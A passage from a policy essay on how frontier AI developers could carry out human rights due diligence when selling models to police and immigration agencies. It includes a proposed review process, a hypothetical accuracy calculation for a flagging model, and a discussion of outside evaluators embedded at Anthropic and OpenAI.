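Hegseth argued against Anthropic partly on democratic grounds, writing that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Garrett Langley, the chief executive of Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates for police across the United States, has made a similar argument about policing. In 2025 he said that communities, not he or his company, should decide whether their local officers help with immigration enforcement.

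Voters can remove a mayor or a president but not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. AI developers can also change their rules without a public vote. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms in 2025. People who rely on a developer's rules for protection could lose it when the developer revises them.

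Langley's position, however, assumes that communities know how others use the technology and that the law is followed. In August 2025 an Illinois state audit found that Flock had given the US border agency access to number-plate data in breach of Illinois law. Flock then paused its federal pilot projects. Illinois legislators had set a limit, but Flock still needed its own checks to comply with it.

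The law can also fall behind the technology. US agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant, and in 2023 Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had broken privacy rules when they bought and used it. A language model can help sort millions of location records, far more than a person could study. A practice may be lawful only because no legislature has yet considered it at that scale. Lawfare argued that the deeper problem in the Pentagon dispute was the use of procurement to settle questions it was never designed to answer. Congress could settle them in public and for every supplier, and a statute would last longer than a usage policy or a contract.

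The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever vendor it likes. A vendor may therefore state its conditions, and an agency may reject them and buy elsewhere.

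That arrangement respects both the elected government's authority and the company's separate responsibility under the Guiding Principles. It fails when the government punishes a vendor for proposing conditions, because other vendors will learn not to propose them. It also works badly when a vendor gives no reasons that outsiders can check. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its training and testing had shown Claude to be unsafe for mass surveillance, but it does not appear to have published an assessment of who would be harmed and how.

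## How a frontier AI developer could carry out this due diligence

A frontier AI developer could borrow much of its due diligence from older vendors. Nokia's sales questionnaire, UNICEF's child rights method and Microsoft's check of its own billing records would all work for sales of a language model. But those methods rely on the vendor knowing roughly what its product does and who will use it, and the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know either.

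### What a general-purpose model changes

A developer trains a language model before any customer has decided whether to use it to translate an asylum interview, summarise a lease or rank people for arrest. Its uses are therefore harder to study in advance than those of a face search tool, which has one main use. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) concludes that developers may be unable to deal with every risk inside the model, because an output that is harmful in one setting can be legitimate in another. For example, a model that refused to copy home addresses would hinder both an officer planning a raid and a court clerk sending hearing notices.

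Many agencies never deal with the developer because they buy from an integrator, a company such as Palantir or Axon that builds a product on another company's model. The integrator has limited information about the model, and the developer has limited information about the agency. BSR warns that if the two have no direct relationship, the integrator may not learn enough about the model to reduce its risks. An agency that notices a fault may also have no way to tell the people who could fix it. A cloud company that resells access to the model can add another contract between the developer and the agency.

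A new release can make an old assessment obsolete. Suppose a developer approves a model for reading typed warrants, and the next version can work out where someone lives from a holiday photograph. Under the same contract, the agency now has a tool for finding people.

The developer may not be able to see how an agency uses its model. Anthropic could not read the prompts that military users typed into its special version of Claude. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has even less control, and often no customer to review, so it has to do its assessment before release.

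### Guidance for generative AI

BSR based its 2025 assessment on three papers it had produced with the UN's B-Tech project. They cover the case for applying the Guiding Principles to generative AI, the human rights risks, and what companies currently do. BSR then traced how harm can pass from the suppliers of training data to the model developer, the integrator, the organisation that deploys the product, and the individual user. It mainly advises these parties to work together, because none of them can prevent most harms alone.

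The most practical advice on sales is in *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. It follows the same logic as the Guiding Principles. The OECD accepts that the maker of a general-purpose model may be linked to harm through hundreds or thousands of customers, and recommends starting with the areas of greatest risk. It lists law enforcement and migration control among the uses that existing frameworks treat as potentially high-risk. Companies can set criteria that flag risky sales for closer review without slowing down the others, and can add these criteria to their existing checks for sanctions and export controls.

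The OECD also gives an example of the difference between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it. A company sells software that monitors workers' messages and flags negative comments about their employer. The buyer, which authorities have reportedly fined for union busting, uses the software to dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to hurt people, the design lacked safeguards, and the customer had a bad record. If a university obtained the same software for a productivity study and secretly monitored its staff, the seller would not have contributed in the same way.

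By this reasoning, a developer would not contribute to abuse merely because a police force bought a writing assistant and secretly used it to profile protesters. The developer would be much more like the seller of the monitoring software if its engineers helped an integrator adapt a model to pick out migrants for an agency whose raids a court had already criticised.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for stronger wording, considers the final text useful but was disappointed that it did not identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. The larger problem for sales to police and immigration agencies is that the advice is general, so a developer still has to decide who can stop a sale and what evidence would justify stopping it.

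### Nine steps, with a decision-maker and a record for each

A developer could combine this guidance with the practices of earlier vendors in the following process.

| Step | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Sales staff open a file; the human rights team can open one too | Dated entry in a register of enforcement sales |
| 2. Standing assessment of a class of use | Human rights lead and head of safety; the chief executive signs | Public report that permits, limits or bars the use |
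| 3. Customer review | A committee on which sales staff have no vote; the human rights lead can block | Written decision, with reasons and any dissent |
| 4. Child rights | A child rights specialist makes the finding; the committee must answer it | Separate finding and reply |
| 5. Conditions for integrators | Legal and engineering leads | Contract terms and a list of approved agencies |
| 6. Monitoring | The team that enforces the usage policy | Quarterly totals and a log of suspensions |
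| 7. Reopening | Human rights lead, without asking the sales team | Notice with a deadline, then a new decision |
| 8. Complaints and remedy | A caseworker outside sales; an independent panel hears appeals | Case file and a written answer to the person |
| 9. Publication | A committee of the board | Annual report with numbers, not just percentages |

The developer would start due diligence when an agency, or a company that sells to one, asks for access to a model. It would also do so when an existing customer moves into enforcement work, such as when an integrator that began with hospital records bids for a police contract.

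Officers who use an ordinary chatbot on their own initiative would not trigger a review, because there is no sale. In those cases, the developer has to rely on how the model behaves. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Policies and Enforcement* (2025) distinguishes rules for customers from "model policies", which govern the model's responses. Such a policy could have the model prompt the officer for a full account of an incident before drafting a use-of-force report like the one an immigration agent requested in Chicago.

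Most of the analysis would go into the standing assessments, each covering a class of use rather than a single customer. The classes should depend on what officers do with the output. Copying an address to post a letter and copying it to plan an arrest are the same task for the model, but the risks are very different, so they belong in different classes. The assessors would list benefits and harms separately, because benefits cannot offset harms.

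Standing assessments also make consultation easier. BSR describes undocumented migrants as a "hidden group" because they may need to stay out of sight and so cannot easily speak up for their rights. A developer could pay immigration lawyers and community organisations to advise on each class of use before any deal is pending. These advisers would not need to see a customer's confidential information, and the developer would not have to find new advisers for every sale.

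In the customer review, the committee would apply the relevant assessment to the actual buyer. It would ask about the agency's past conduct, what officers do when the model produces a result, how a person can challenge it, and who runs the computers. The human rights lead could block the sale, and only the chief executive could overrule the block, in writing and with a copy to the board.

The child rights specialist would ask whether officers will use the product on children or on adults who live with children. The specialist would report separately so that the committee does not overlook children who are not in the database.

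When the developer sells through an integrator, the contract should name the agency and forbid resale to others. The integrator would have to put the same conditions in its own contract with the agency and pass on complaints and error reports to the developer. In return, the developer would share test results and disclose known weaknesses. Each agency should have its own access key, so that the developer can cut off one agency without cutting off a hospital that uses the same integrator.

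The developer would monitor use mainly through totals, such as the number of results that officers rejected as wrong. If the model runs on an agency's private servers, the integrator could build in a counter and report the figures. If an agency refuses to share even these, the developer should supply the model only for work that would be acceptable without monitoring, such as translating public notices.

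BSR also advises companies to enforce a policy equally against all kinds of customers. A developer that did this could answer a charge of selective enforcement, like the one Anthropic faced, with a record of similar decisions about other governments and private companies.

The human rights lead would reopen a decision after a credible report of abuse, a critical court ruling, a change in the agency's orders, or the release of a new model. Agencies could keep using the version the committee approved until the new review is finished. They should do so for weeks rather than years, because an old model may have security flaws or make more mistakes than its replacement.

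Handling complaints is the hardest step, because an arrested person may never learn that a model was involved. The complaints channel should accept reports from lawyers and relatives, never ask about immigration status, and never pass a name to the agency without consent. BSR recommends a single point of contact so that companies cannot keep sending the person to each other. The integrator is often the natural choice because it knows the product, but the developer should take over if the integrator does not respond. Remedies could include preserving the model's output for a court case, correcting the record and, if the developer contributed to the harm, compensation.

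At the end of each year, the developer would publish its standing assessments and the number of sales it approved, limited, refused, reopened and suspended. It should also publish how many approved uses it cannot monitor.

### A model that flags people for an immigration agency

Suppose an integrator wants to license a model that uses court records, travel data and social media posts to flag people for an immigration agency's officers to visit. The case is hypothetical, but like ICE's contract with Thomson Reuters, it involves monitoring a million people. The inputs below are assumptions, not estimates of how a real system performs.

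| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| People monitored | 1,000,000 |
| True targets, who meet the agency's legal criteria | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity, the share of true targets the model flags | 90% |
| Specificity, the share of other people it leaves alone | 99% |
| Wrongly flagged people who live with children | 40% |
| Children living with each of those people | 2 |

The model correctly flags 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 people and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,000 people who are not targets, or 9,990 people. About 8 percent of the 10,890 flags are therefore correct. If 40 percent of the wrongly flagged people live with two children each, the mistakes affect 9,990 × 0.40 × 2 = 7,992 children. The number would be lower if some of the flagged adults lived together.

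When only one person in 1,000 is a true target, the committee should ask what share of the model's flags is correct, because overall accuracy can mislead. The model classifies almost 990,000 of the million people correctly, so a salesperson could truthfully call it 99 percent accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9 percent accurate.

Specificity matters most here. Raising sensitivity to 100 percent would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 8 to 9 percent. The next table varies specificity and keeps the other assumptions the same.

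| Assumed specificity | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Children affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,990 | 8% | about 8,000 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 47% | about 800 |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 90% | about 80 |

These figures are for a single check of the records, but a monitoring service runs continuously. If the model checked everyone monthly and its mistakes were independent each time, it would wrongly flag about 113,500 people at least once in a year at 99 percent specificity. In practice it would probably repeat many of its mistakes about the same people, so the number would fall between 9,990 and 113,500.

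The request triggers a review, and the committee consults the standing assessment for flagging people. Suppose the developer had already decided in that assessment that flags may lead to home visits only if an independent test, on the kind of records the agency holds, finds that at least nine in ten flags are right. That threshold is a value judgement, and a developer could defend a different one. At 99 percent specificity, the model falls far short of the nine-in-ten threshold.

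The integrator might reply that trained analysts will check each flag before officers act. Suppose the analysts catch 95 percent of the wrong flags and keep all the right ones. About 500 wrong flags would remain alongside 900 right ones, so 64 percent would be right, and the mistakes would still affect about 400 children. The checks would help a great deal, but the system would still fail the test. The assumption about the analysts is also generous, because people who expect flags to be right may well miss more of the mistakes.

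The child rights specialist adds that the model's errors about adults would send officers to thousands of homes with children. The integrator has no plan for children whose parents are detained by mistake. The committee therefore refuses the sale. It also records that the agency loses 900 correct leads as a result, some of which might concern dangerous people. The agency can still pursue them by other means, and the integrator may find another model.

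The committee could offer a narrower licence to summarise files in cases the agency has already opened for other reasons. The summaries would carry risks too, such as leaving out a court order that protects someone from removal, so the committee would set conditions and ask for monthly totals of cases and files. If the agency opens 5,000 cases a month and the model processes a million files, someone is probably using it for the work the committee refused. The developer could then suspend the agency's access key and reopen the decision.

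The integrator could also return with a better model. At 99.99 percent specificity, about 90 percent of flags would be right, and the system would barely meet the accuracy threshold. The committee would still have to consider what happens to the 100 people wrongly flagged, whether they can appeal, and whether the agency should be monitoring the other 999,000 at all.

### Cost, secrecy and lost contracts

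Companies often object that due diligence is expensive. The OECD replies that responsible companies find it easier to attract investors and customers and to enter new markets. That may be true in general, but an immigration agency that wants to buy quickly may prefer a supplier that asks fewer questions.

Large developers can afford this due diligence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building independent evaluation of AI. One percent of Anthropic's share would be $2 million a year, enough for eight specialists if each cost $250,000. Cost is a stronger objection for small integrators, and BSR accepts that many lack the staff and technical skills. The developer could let them rely on its standing assessments, so that they only need to assess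 their own product and customer.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Some agencies have good reason to conceal an operation, and staff without a security clearance may not be allowed to read the contract. The developer could include people with security clearances on its review committee and publish the standing assessment without naming the customer. But if nobody at the company may know what the agency does with a model that locates people, the developer can't judge the risk and should decline that use.

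The developer will lose some contracts. It could lose more if the draft US procurement clause on refusals rules out conditional sales, or if a government responds to a refusal as harshly as the Pentagon did to Anthropic's. The developer can reduce its losses by publishing its rules before it bids, because withdrawing from a tender costs much less than ending a service that both the company and the agency depend on. Some losses are unavoidable, so the board should decide in advance how much revenue it is prepared to give up.

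### Weak leverage and assessments as cover

A developer has little leverage over an agency that can quickly switch to another model. It may have more over the integrator, which has built and tested its product around the developer's model and wants early access to the next one. Developers could also gain leverage by sharing standing assessments with each other, but they would need legal advice before agreeing to refuse the same customers, because competition law may forbid it.

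Developers lose most of this leverage when integrators can download other models. If a developer refuses an integrator, the integrator may use a free model instead, and the people its system flags may be no better off. But the developer would not be helping to build the system, and the replacement may perform worse or take longer to adapt. Whether refusal protects anyone depends on how large those differences in performance and adaptation time are, which the committee should estimate.

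The most damaging objection is that a company may use an assessment to defend a decision it has already made. Google did not follow BSR's main advice on Project Nimbus, and a longer procedure might only have given it more documents to cite in its defence.

Two features of this process would make that harder. The developer sets the thresholds before it knows which customer they will affect, as with the nine-in-ten rule in the flagging case. The register also records when the review began and when executives promised the sale, so an outside reader could spot an assessment that came too late to affect the decision. If a developer reviews 200 enforcement sales and never changes or refuses one, investors would have good reason to doubt the process. All of this requires that someone outside the company can read the records.

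### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two frontier developers gave outsiders unusual access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the evidence behind them, so evaluators would examine it and report their conclusions.

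Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

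OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. Their terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week pilot. OpenAI must approve the staff involved, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

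Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators see unreleased models and internal records, which are among their most valuable secrets. A developer that can do this could let a human rights assessor with the right clearance read a contract with an immigration agency. These arrangements therefore weaken the claim that government sales are too sensitive for any outsider to examine. Giving the full report to a board committee and publishing a shorter version would also work well for such contracts.

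The evaluators' first assessments at OpenAI cover alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend, and safeguards during training and internal use, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). None of the announced projects appears to cover sales to police or immigration agencies. Experts in deceptive AI would also need help from immigration lawyers and child rights specialists to assess such a sale.

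The limits on publication could be a bigger problem when assessing contracts than when assessing models. Anthropic can remove customer data, among other categories, from METR's reports, and an assessor of a sale to ICE would depend heavily on information about the customer. In the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was able to tell readers about the removals, which is far better than silence, but readers still cannot check the reasoning.

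Assessors' access to employees also matters. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

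Such a rule may be acceptable in a study of training data, but it could ruin an assessment of a government contract. An engineer who knows what a customer is storing, as some at Microsoft allegedly did, is unlikely to approach an assessor who must tell the employer first.

A human rights version would therefore need terms that let the assessor choose which customer files to read, including approvals that caused no controversy, and interview staff in private. The developer would also have to get the agency's consent to share its information with the assessor when they sign the contract, because it may have no right to do so later. If the agency refuses, the committee should weigh that refusal before deciding whether to approve the sale.
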